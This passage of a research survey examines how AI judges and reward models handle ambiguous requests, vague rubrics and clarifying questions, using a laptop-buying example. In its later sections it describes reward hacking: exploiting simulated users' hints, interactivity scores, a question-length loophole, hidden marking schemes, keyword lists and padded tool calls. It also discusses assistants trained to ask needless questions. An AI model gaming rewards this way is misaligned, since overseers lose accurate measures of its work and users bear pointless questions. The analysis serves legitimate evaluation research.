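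For rules that govern AI systems, He and colleagues use a related measure, the entropy of a panel's verdicts. An even split between "complies" and "doesn't comply" gives 1 bit, and an 80/20 split gives 0.72. They reduce the entropy by rewriting rules repeatedly, as a government agency might, or by telling the judges how to interpret them, as courts do with canons of construction. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues also cite work by Clifford and colleagues, in which different models applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a set of principles can be evaluated only together with whoever interprets it.

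### Hidden choices of meaning

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a panel of judges should disagree when reasonable people differ over what benefits humanity, so not all of this disagreement is a defect. Rewriting the rule until the judges agree would only hide that someone has chosen one moral position over another.

They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one without the debate or justification people would normally go through. Their term covers vagueness as well as ambiguity. People and institutions settle vague terms all the time, but the paper argues that models differ in three ways. The same model answers huge numbers of people, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable decision-maker to appeal to.

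One example is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The Bible contains passages that might or might not qualify. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't show that the book is a borderline case.

AI judges do something similar when they turn a rubric into a score. OpenAI has proposed a rubric for detecting political bias that includes terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", and a judge must decide what each term means before applying it. Defining the terms can remove ambiguity but not vagueness. A rubric can define exactly which kind of harm it covers and still leave the judge to decide whether a particular reply is harmful enough to fail.

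The argument is conceptual, and its examples illustrate the danger without showing how common it is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful, and that this is a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe. One judge that treats $500 as the limit for "cheap" does little harm to a family that can look at other laptops. But if developers train several popular assistants on that judge's scores, those assistants could apply the same undisclosed limit for millions of shoppers.

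One simple remedy is for a judge to report that a reply passes on one interpretation and fails on another, instead of giving one score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a content-moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the policy's writers so they can clarify the policy.

### Whether a more precise rubric helps

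Replacing "appropriate price" with "under $500" in a vague rubric will make judges agree about every laptop, but they may all disagree with the parent. Suppose laptop prices and parents' thresholds are both spread evenly from $400 to $600. Judges who each pick their own threshold at random from that range will disagree with the parent about whether a laptop is cheap enough a third of the time. A fixed limit of $500 reduces that to a quarter, but a limit of $400 raises it to a half. The fixed limit leads to less disagreement with the parent than the vague rubric only if it is between about $442 and $558.

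A precise instruction can also remove information from the labels. If annotators pick their own thresholds, 40% of them will accept the $520 laptop, which matches the share of parents who would accept it. A reward model could learn that share from enough labels. With a $500 limit, every annotator rejects the laptop, and the reward model learns that a $520 laptop is never cheap. The vague instruction works better here only because these annotators happen to have the same range of thresholds as the parents. If most of them earned more than the parents did, their labels would be misleading too.

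A rubric can be precise and still leave open when a reply should ask for clarification. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to health questions, includes criteria that credit a reply for seeking missing context. Such criteria could offset a judge's tendency to prefer replies that already contain something to use. For the laptop request, the equivalent would be "asks what the daughter will use it for". But that criterion would also reward unnecessary questions, so someone still has to decide how unclear a request must be before asking deserves credit. The criterion "If the reply assumes a price limit, it states the limit" avoids some of this trouble, because a judge can check it without deciding what the limit should be.

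There are also good reasons to leave some standards vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues note that flexible wording lets laws adapt to circumstances their drafters didn't foresee, and lets officials apply a general principle to very different cases. Similarly, "appropriate length" allows two lines about a laptop and two pages about a disputed will, which a word limit would not. OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice about style. KIberblick reports that the new Model Spec drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can depend more on users' preferences.

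Dong, Thorburn and colleagues found that more ambiguous proposals didn't win more support across opposing groups in four online public discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In a British experiment on political questions, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or mildly positive ones, while opposition hardly changed. These are correlations, and they concern political proposals. Vagueness can still help people with different aims agree on a text, but these findings give a developer little reason to keep a rubric vague just so that everyone on the team will sign it.

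People who apply a vague standard need examples to guide them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a judge could compare each new case with past decisions, much as a common-law court does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. A $3,000 laptop would teach a judge almost nothing about what counts as "cheap", but a $520 one would teach more if the example explained which parents should get it and what the assistant should tell them about the price.

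## Does giving judges the missing context improve their verdicts?

Even with a perfect rubric, a judge who doesn't know what the daughter will do with the laptop has to assume something. Malaviya and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, supplying the missing fact, with a method they call contextualized evaluation. A language model invents facts about the user, and the judge reads them along with the request.

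### Inventing a user

The method presents these facts as questions and answers. A language model first decides whether knowing more about the user would help. If so, it writes up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For the laptop, one might be "What will she use it for?", with the answers "school work", "video editing" and "games". Three models then vote on the questions, and the method keeps only those that all three rate as important. Finally, GPT-4o picks one answer to each question so that the answers are consistent with each other.

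The team also had 251 people check the questions and answers for 154 requests. By majority vote, they rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. So the judges in the main experiment probably read some facts that a real user wouldn't have cared about.

Suppose the chosen answers are "video editing" and "up to $1,000". The experiment had three settings:

- With no context, two models answer the bare request, perhaps with two $350 laptops, and the judge picks one without knowing about the video editing.
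- With context for the judge only, the replies are the same, but the judge can now see that neither laptop is any use to this parent.
- With context for both, the models know about the video editing too, so the judge compares two laptops chosen for it.

### How the verdicts changed

Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models that had similar rankings at the time. Five AI judges judged the replies to all 1,881 requests that the earlier screening had marked as needing context, and no model judged its own replies. Three people judged the replies to each of 100 requests per model pair in each setting, for 2,700 ratings in total. The models are long out of date, so the scores are useful mainly as a test of the method.

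The table shows agreement, the average percentage of verdicts on a request that matched the majority verdict.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| | AI | 68.0 | 78.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| | AI | 64.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
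| | AI | 73.2 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

Agreement among AI judges rose by about 3 to 11 points, and every rise was statistically significant. Human agreement also rose in every comparison, but the rise was significant only for Claude and Llama when both the models and the judges had the context.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because three people choosing between two replies by coin toss would score 75% on this measure, and five AI judges would score 69%. The judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the score expected from chance, so their verdicts weren't necessarily random. But people were far from consistent even when they had the context.

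The judges' instructions changed along with the context. AI judges without context were asked to choose the better reply, while those with it had to check whether each reply reflected each of the user's answers and prefer the one that reflected more. Human judges given the context had to rate both replies against every answer before choosing. A checklist can make judges more consistent whatever is on it. The share of requests on which most AI judges declared a tie fell from 6–8% to under 1%, as one would expect if they were counting items. Separating the two effects would have required judges who saw the context but got the original instructions.

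Judges with context also cited style, length or tone less often in their reasons, by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and cited content more often. The same problem affects this result, because the new instructions told the AI judges to mention the context in their reasons.

Judges can also agree more with each other without giving better verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five AI judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' criteria. Malaviya and colleagues couldn't compare their judges' verdicts with those of real users, because the users in their contexts were invented.

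### A reversed ranking

Context also changed which model won.

| Setting | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | AI judges: GPT-4o | AI judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judge only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Both | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Human judges preferred Gemini to GPT-4o when no one had the context, and they still did when they were given the context but the replies had been written without it. They preferred GPT-4o when the models had the context too, because GPT-4o wrote better replies once it knew about the user. Only the AI judges, which were the ones following the checklist, reversed their verdict on the same replies. Among human judges, Gemma lost to Jamba 39–54 without context but won 49–34 when both models and judges had it.

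The human reversals are based on few requests. Gemini led 49% to 40%, or 40 requests to 33, and coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. GPT-4o's later lead, 48 requests to 30, is harder to attribute to chance.

### Whose circumstances a default answer suits

If a model answers without knowing who is asking, its answer may suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 requests for each of twelve attributes, such as age and income, without any context. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different users, for example those with low or high incomes. The default answers seemed to suit Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults best. They also suited people with basic knowledge of the subject better than experts.

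The human check was small and gave mixed support for the AI ratings. On 25 requests per attribute, the rank correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. Income probably matters most for a word like "cheap", so it is too early to conclude that assistants recommend laptops for the well-off.

### Scoring one reply for several users

Contextualized evaluation doesn't test whether an assistant should have asked a clarifying question, because the judge compares only answers. A question would probably lose to them anyway. "What will she use it for?" reflects none of the facts on the judge's checklist, while a guess that happens to suit the invented parent reflects several. When the replying model also has the context, it has no reason to ask.

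GPT-4o also invents context by choosing answers that are consistent with each other, but it may not pick school work or video editing as often as real parents mean them. If it picks school work, the judge will give the $350 guess full marks, and the verdict won't reflect that the same reply fails parents who mean video editing.

A developer could expose the guess by scoring the same reply under both contexts. With the invented values used earlier for the four replies, the results would be:

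| Reply | Average at 60/40 | Average at 95/5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stated assumption | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Overton response | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifying question | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The worst case shows that the guess is useless to somebody, and the average shows how much that matters. Using the worst case alone would favour asking clarifying questions too often, as would using the 1st-percentile scores of a distributional reward model. The average alone might hide the danger a reply poses to a few people. Calculating it also requires a realistic estimate of how common each reading is, which an invented context doesn't provide.

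Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, did something close to this with advice on health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first without a specified user and then for users of low, medium and high vulnerability. A typical reply scored 5 out of 7 with no user specified, 5 or 6 for a low-vulnerability user, and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for a highly vulnerable one. The team didn't formally validate these ratings against human ones, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

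They also tried adding up to five facts about the user to the request itself. Some versions used the facts people said they would be most likely to mention, and others used the facts professionals considered most relevant. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the user's profile. A judge may therefore need to know more about users than they would normally type.

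### Context from real users

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real users instead of invented ones, paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. For 5,657 health conversations, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as an illness or a medication. An AI judge rated ChatGPT's replies with and without a profile built from those earlier chats.

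About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk once the judge had the profile. Only 6–10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Fitness advice changed most, from 28–38% high-risk to 55–68%, depending on the country. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights can look harmless until the judge learns that the user has an ulcer or recently had surgery.

These are ratings of risk, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came to harm. The 5,657 conversations were also already riskier than average. A judge that has read a list of illnesses may rate any advice as riskier, whether it's good or bad. Clinicians would have to rate the same replies to show how much of the change was justified. Still, the contexts were real, and the assistant could in principle have used them without asking anything.

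### Choosing a context, then judging within it

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits a judgement into working out the likely contexts and then deciding which reply is better in each one. Its reward model takes the context as an input, unlike reward models that learn from labels whose context is hidden.

Write Δz for how much better one reply is than another in context z, and P(z) for the probability of that context. Adding a hat to each marks the model's estimate. Averaging over the contexts gives Δ, the overall difference between the two replies, and the model's error in estimating it has an upper limit:

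|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ P(z) × |Δz − Δ̂z| + Σ |Δ̂z| × |P(z) − P̂(z)|

The first sum covers mistakes made within a context, and the second covers mistakes about which context applies. The school guess is better than the clarifying question by 0.2 for school parents and worse by 0.8 for video parents, so at 60/40 it is worse by 0.2 overall. If a model gets both differences right but puts the share of school parents at 90%, it will rate the guess as better by 0.1, an error of 0.3. The first sum is then zero, and the second is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.3, which accounts for the whole error. Better information about what parents want would help this model, while more labels comparing laptops for a known use would not.

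To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 pairs of examples in which changing the context changes which reply is better. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay on nutrition and history is better if the student is writing for a nutrition class, but one on sales is better for a business competition. No judge can be right more than half the time on average without seeing the context.

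With a written criterion such as "considers the economic impact", GPT-4 Turbo was right 90% of the time. With a description of the student's situation, it was right 75% of the time, because it also had to work out what that situation required. A judge would likewise have to infer "must run video-editing software" from "my daughter makes films with her friends". A small model that the team trained on such examples scored 98.5% with criteria and 96% with situations. On another team's dataset it scored 79%, still ten points above the best of the other models.

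A model can also infer the context from a user's past choices. In a test with five invented users, the trained model was right 53% of the time with no information about the user, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier preferences, and 80% with the true profile. An inferred profile might show that a parent usually likes short answers or low prices, but it is less likely to show that the daughter has just taken up film-making.

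### Context that judges ignore

A judge may not use the context it is given. Pitis and colleagues told judges to prefer bad replies, which should have reversed most of their verdicts. One reward model, UltraRM, agreed with people's preferences in 77% of cases without the instruction and 72% with it. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%, so it used the instruction much more than UltraRM did.

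In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in reward models that read a user's past choices before scoring a new reply. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history, so that it described a user with the opposite tastes, about 86% of the models' initially correct predictions stayed the same. The history had greatly improved the models' accuracy in training, so they were using it in some way, perhaps by relying on clues such as the subjects the user had asked about. The researchers then used each past choice to adjust a small set of the model's weights, which improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

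The effect of context also varies with the task. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that information explaining a request consistently helped AI judges assess safety on one set of new prompts but made no significant difference on another.

### Turning context into criteria

Judges do much better when someone has already worked out what the context requires. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of replies, one written to meet a particular user's criteria and the other to avoid them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, was right 72–76% of the time without the criteria, depending on the subject, and 98–99% of the time with them. The task somewhat favored it, because it had written the replies from those same criteria.

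Pasting users' earlier posts into the prompt made off-the-shelf reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. *P-GenRM* (2026) likewise infers a description of the user and a set of criteria for each case instead of using a fixed profile.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn such criteria into a reward:

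r(x, y) = Σ wk × s(ck, x, y)

Here s is the score of reply y to request x on criterion ck, and wk is the weight of that criterion. Suppose "runs video-editing software" has a weight of 0.6 and "costs under $1,000" has 0.4. The $350 laptop gets 0.4 and the $900 one gets 1. For a school parent, the developer would replace the first criterion, which could reverse the ranking without new preference labels.

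Some reward models now accept criteria they haven't seen in training. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles, then trained a model to rank replies by any principle written in ordinary language. A developer could give this model the principle "If the request doesn't say what the laptop is for, prefer a reply that asks or states its assumption." That would reward the desired behaviour without inventing context, such as a daughter, but someone would still have to decide when asking is worth the parent's time.

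*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its principles from people's written comments on replies. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the code was readable, and the team trained reward models to predict them. Users can then name the principle they want a reply scored on. To remove unreliable judgements, the researchers kept a principle only if every annotator of the reply had mentioned something similar. Like other methods for removing annotators' errors, this filter can also discard a less common reading of the request.

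## What changes when a reply is judged by how the conversation ends?

A clarifying question helps only once the user has answered it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose waiting until then to judge it. Their double-turn labels record a preference after the user has answered the question and seen the reply that follows, whereas ordinary single-turn labels record one after the annotator has seen only the question.

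### How double-turn labels work

The method ranks the possible replies to a request in five steps:

1. The assistant writes several clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. A simulated user, who has one particular answer in mind, responds to each question.
3. The assistant reads the response and gives a final answer.
4. The final answer scores 1 if it matches what the user had in mind and 0 if it doesn't. The direct answer takes the same test without the extra exchange.
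5. The method repeats this for users with other answers in mind and averages the scores. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer ranks higher.

Suppose ten parents send the laptop request, six for school work and four for video editing. The assistant could guess and recommend the school laptop, ask "What will she use it for?" or ask "What colour does she like?" The guess suits six parents, so it scores 0.6. Asking about use gets all ten parents the right laptop and scores 1. Asking about colour doesn't help the assistant choose, so the assistant still recommends the school laptop and again scores 0.6. The tie-break puts the colour question below the guess. Training on pairs ranked this way teaches the assistant to prefer a useful question to a guess, but to guess rather than ask a useless question.

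The useful question wins because the method averages the scores before breaking ties. If each parent voted instead and broke ties in favour of the shorter conversation, the six school parents would choose the guess, and it would win 6–4. To fix the labels, the method has to judge replies by how the conversation ends and also count how many users each reply satisfies.

The tie-break is the only penalty for asking, and it is very small. If 95 parents in 100 meant school work, asking would still outscore guessing, 1 to 0.95, even though it would take up all 100 parents' time to help five of them. The experiment made this worse by simulating one user for each distinct answer in the dataset, so a rare reading counted as much as a common one.

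### Results on factual questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions. Annotators marked the ambiguous questions and listed an answer for each reading. The test set has 788 unambiguous questions and 1,172 ambiguous ones, which average 3.7 answers each. The table shows answer F1 for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system gives the answers users wanted and no others.

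| Training | Assistant's turns | Unambiguous | Ambiguous | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| To ask, from examples | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| To ask, then an ordinary reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| To ask, then double-turn labels | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Free to ask or answer, double-turn labels | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, but it slightly lowered Llama 3's score. It raised Llama 2's score from 25.9 to 28.3, while double-turn labels raised that score to 32.8. Gemma scored 29.5 with the ordinary reward model and 33.9 with double-turn labels.

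Both methods ranked the same sets of clarifying questions, so this comparison shows that double-turn labels are better at picking out useful questions. It doesn't test whether ordinary reward models prefer guesses to questions, because the sets included no direct answers. The double-turn labels also had an advantage because they were based on the correct answers to the training questions, which the ordinary reward model didn't use.

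The version that could choose between asking and answering is closer to what a real assistant needs, and its results are much weaker. With Llama 2, its choices matched the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had chosen at random while giving the same number of direct answers. Choosing at random would also have lowered answer quality only slightly, from an F1 of 24.3 to 23.4.

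A clarifying question helps only if the assistant can use the response, and the assistant may still get an unambiguous question wrong, so agreement with those labels isn't quite the right test. The researchers also measured how well the assistant recognised unambiguous questions that it could already answer correctly. It did so 61.9% of the time, against 55.4% for random choices. A separate model trained to detect ambiguity matched the human labels better, at 59.0%, but led to slightly worse answers.

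### A simulated user who knows the answer

The gains on unambiguous questions are suspicious, because clarification should add little when a question has only one reading. With Llama 3, asking with double-turn labels scored 11.7 points higher than answering directly on unambiguous questions, almost as much as the 12.5-point gain on ambiguous ones.

Hints from the simulated user may explain part of this. In the tests, GPT-4 played the user. It was given the target answer and told to respond in a way that pointed to the answer without including it. The researchers threw out any response that included the answer, but a response could still give a clue without containing the whole answer.

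In three of the five published examples of unambiguous questions, the user's wording seems to hint at the answer. Asked when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out, the assistant asked whether the user meant the one released in 2013 or 2022. The user chose 2013, and the assistant correctly answered August 7, 2013. The model trained to answer directly had said 2010. In another example, a user who wanted the winners of the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize asked for "the individuals who won", and the plural suggests that there was more than one. A third user asked about "islands and islets", which is how the expected answer described them.

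A clue can make a useless question look useful. A simulated parent who knows that the $900 editing laptop is the right answer might respond to "What colour does she like?" with "Something that suits a young film-maker." The assistant would then recommend the right laptop, and the colour question would get full marks. Training on many labels like this would teach the assistant to ask for clues. It could also explain the poor timing, since an assistant that gets clues from almost any question has little reason to stop asking.

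There are also more innocent explanations. Some of the questions marked unambiguous have two readings. AmbigQA accepts only Jamie Foxx as the singer in the background of "Gold Digger", although annotators of an earlier dataset also named Ray Charles. An extra exchange might also help a small model recall a fact. To separate these effects, someone would need to repeat the test with users who know which reading they intend but don't know the answer.

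### Looking several turns ahead

One extra exchange is enough for the laptop but not for writing an essay together. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue and averaging the reward:

reward = average of [task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity]

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each one. An AI judge rates interactivity, or how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1. The simulated user pursues a goal throughout the conversation, such as reproducing a particular article.

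One of the team's examples shows why the later turns matter. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but leaves several choices open. One reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user hadn't requested, while the other asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness favoured the code, and both replies scored zero on immediate task success. When the scoring included two or three future turns, the question scored much higher than the code.

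The team trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The version that kept simulating new conversations during training raised maths accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of working code from 11% to 13%. Its interactivity score on document editing rose from 62 to 92 out of 100. This gain is the largest but the least informative, because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

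An assistant can exploit the same part of the reward. A lively question can earn interactivity points even if the answer changes nothing, and once the length penalty reaches its cap of 1, further questions don't increase it. The main safeguard is the score for task success, since a chatty conversation that ends in broken code loses those points. But that score doesn't protect the user from needless questions in a conversation that ends well.

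Wu and colleagues then tested the assistant on a different set of questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But when no clarification was needed, it answered directly 72% of the time, down from 90%.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many requests are ambiguous. In the laptop example, asking a question scores 0.2 more than guessing when the question is needed and loses 0.2 when it isn't. At those values, and if every question is a good one, the trained assistant does better only when more than about a third of requests need a question. Malaviya and colleagues surveyed real queries and estimated that between 19% and 39% were subjective, incomplete or ambiguous, so the habit of asking could easily do more harm than good.

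### Putting a price on each question

In the double-turn method, a question costs almost nothing. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price in the prompt and train the assistant to respond to it:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × words in the final answer

The assistant can guess, ask, or give an Overton response, from which the simulated user picks out the relevant part. Accuracy is an F1 score out of 100. A developer could raise β for someone listening in a car, who can't skim a long reply, or raise α for someone who hates being asked questions.

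For the laptop at 60/40, suppose one recommendation takes 10 words and two take 25. The best reply then changes with the prices:

| Price per question (α) | Price per word (β) | Guess | Question | Overton response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 59 | 79 | 97.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 30 | −25 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −25 |

Before training, Gemma 2 9B couldn't make this calculation, and on AmbigQA questions it asked for clarification more often when the prompt raised the penalty for asking. After training, it asked less often as that penalty (α) rose and gave fewer Overton responses as the penalty for them (β) rose, including at penalty values that weren't in its training.

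Training also improved the answers. On ambiguous questions, the trained assistant's F1 was 19.9, compared with 14.3 for an untrained one that always answered and 16.3 for one that always asked. Averaged over all the penalties for asking, including a penalty of zero, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 40% of ambiguous questions and 26% of unambiguous ones. On a second dataset of questions about company accounts, the figures were 43% and 21%. The assistant distinguished the two kinds of question better than chance, but it still asked many questions that the user didn't need.

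Berant and colleagues also told their simulated user the intended reading but not the correct answer, which removed the most obvious source of hints. With this user, an untrained model's F1 on unambiguous questions fell from 35.6 to 31.9 when it always asked for clarification. This is only weak evidence that hints inflated the double-turn results, because the models and the selection of questions were different.

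A simulated user can also cheat by ignoring a poor reply and answering from its own knowledge. The assistant would get credit for a conversation in which it did nothing useful. To prevent this, the team discarded conversations in which more than half of the words in the user's final answer were missing from the assistant's. In the tests on company accounts, only the assistant could see the document, so the user had no other source for an answer. The team also looked for the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over many conversations, because a single conversation can score well by luck.

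These checks don't close a loophole in the formula, which penalizes words in the final answer but not in the question. An assistant could ask, "Would you like the $350 model for school work or the $900 one for video editing?" and deliver most of an Overton response while incurring only the penalty for one question. The user might not mind that question, but a much longer one would incur the same penalty. The team limited the assistant to one question per conversation, which at least prevents it from doing this repeatedly.

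### When the outcome costs too much to check

A coding assistant can take dozens of steps to finish a task, so simulating every conversation to its end requires a lot of computation. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, judged that running a coding agent for up to 30 steps after every set of questions would take too much. These runs also wouldn't show why a question had helped. Instead, they measured which kinds of missing information affected the outcome, then rewarded questions that asked for that information.

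In one experiment, a coding agent attempted repairs from real bug reports after some of the details had been deleted. A repair counted as successful if it passed the repository's own tests. Across 700 attempts, the deletions cut the success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. The presence of error messages and similar evidence best predicted success, although the margins of error for the different kinds of information overlapped.

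The team then trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarifying questions. Its reward is the average of four scores, each of which guards against a different kind of bad question:

- *Non-redundancy* penalises questions that the report already answers. Without it, a model told that a build fails with exit code 1 could ask for the exit code.
- *Diversity* penalises repeated questions and stock ones that would fit almost any report, such as a general request for version numbers.
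- *Answerability* is the share of questions whose answers appear in the original report. It discourages questions about the program's internal workings that a user couldn't observe.
- *Task relevance* gives more credit for the kinds of information that best predicted success.

A set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for later checks. Redundancy is checked before answerability because redundant questions are easy to answer and would otherwise earn high answerability scores.

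The next table shows results on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
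| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |

With the complete report, the agent fixed 41.6% of the bugs. CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so the two were about equally successful, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. A larger share of its questions were about errors, 26% compared with 10% for GPT-5.

Most of CLARITI's questions still failed the answerability test. A user would face about three questions per report and could answer roughly one with new information. The test may be too strict, because real users often know things they didn't put in the report, but it may be too lenient for users who copied in details they don't understand.

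The reason for the improvement is less clear. Removing the answerability score lowered the success rate by 12 points, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from this that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's instructions. But removing the score lowered the share of answerable questions by only three points, and the model had a slightly higher share before reinforcement learning, when it fixed just as few bugs. Something other than that share must account for much of the drop in success.

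All four scores are averages or proportions, so they can reward a model for asking too little. One safe question can get full marks for answerability even if the agent needs three facts. But reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions, from 1.5 to 3.0. The trained model asked none about one report for which GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable. The team suggests that this restraint was a by-product of the penalties, not a deliberate policy.

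### Rewards that pay for needless questions

Training can easily produce an assistant that asks too many questions. *One Policy Is Enough*, a 2026 study of chemistry software, found a similar problem with calls to tools rather than questions to users. It tested a reward that gave credit for every necessary call and did not penalize extra ones. The model made 18.3 calls per problem when about 3.2 were needed. Half were repeats, and in 97% of attempts the model used up its allowance without answering. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls reduced the number to about 3.1.

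A reward for questions can have the same flaw. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for each question that elicited information from text hidden from it. The model could ask up to five questions per task, with no penalty for asking. The hidden text included the recommended procedure and the required contents of the finished document, so the model could score well by getting the user to reveal the marking scheme.

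Its questions suggest that it may have learned to do this. For a plan to teach maths to young children, it asked how it could "create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the students' engagement. This is an odd question for a teacher who wants help writing the plan, because answering it means doing the assistant's job, but a simulated user that has the procedure can answer it easily. The trained model's documents met 65% of the requirements, up from 50% before training, and some of that gain may depend on users who know exactly what the finished document should contain.

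Three people with graduate-level backgrounds compared 30 pairs of outputs and preferred the trained model's questions over those of OpenAI's o3-mini, 62% to 20%. They had instructions to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, and they didn't have to answer any. A parent who wants a laptop recommendation might find "How can a laptop support a young person's creativity?" inspiring and still be no closer to a recommendation.

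Rewards based on wording are even easier to exploit. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) trained models to ask for context missing from a photograph, such as the country where a driver was on the left. Part of the reward came from matching listed words and phrases. For questions about cultural background, the words included "country", "law" and "custom", and a phrase such as "which type" earned extra credit. If a similar list for laptops contained "budget" and "use", a model could earn the points with an unhelpful question such as "Which type of budget does she use?"

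Another part of their reward gave 0.5 points if the user's response changed the final answer. A question that makes no difference gets none of these points, but one that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets as many as one that corrects a mistake. As safeguards, Cao and colleagues penalised questions that merely rephrased the original, compared each question with one that a person had checked, and had a separate model decide whether to ask at all. They also judged the complete system by the accuracy of its answers, so a rise in the question reward alone wouldn't count as success.

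Their results suggest that asking every time can make answers worse as well as slower. On ClearVQA, another set of questions about images, their largest model was right 20.5% of the time when it always asked and 34.5% when the separate model decided whether to ask. The gap is surprisingly large, since those decisions were right only 53% of the time there.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a question by how much the response changes what the assistant does next. After the user responds, the method compares two probabilities of the assistant's next message, one with the response and one with "No information found" in its place:

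information reward = average over tokens of [ln P(token | response) − ln P(token | no response)]

A question about colour earns no reward if the assistant would recommend the same grey laptop whatever the user answers. But a change in the recommendation isn't always an improvement. "Tell me all about your daughter" could prompt a long answer that changes every sentence of the recommendation but not the choice of laptop.

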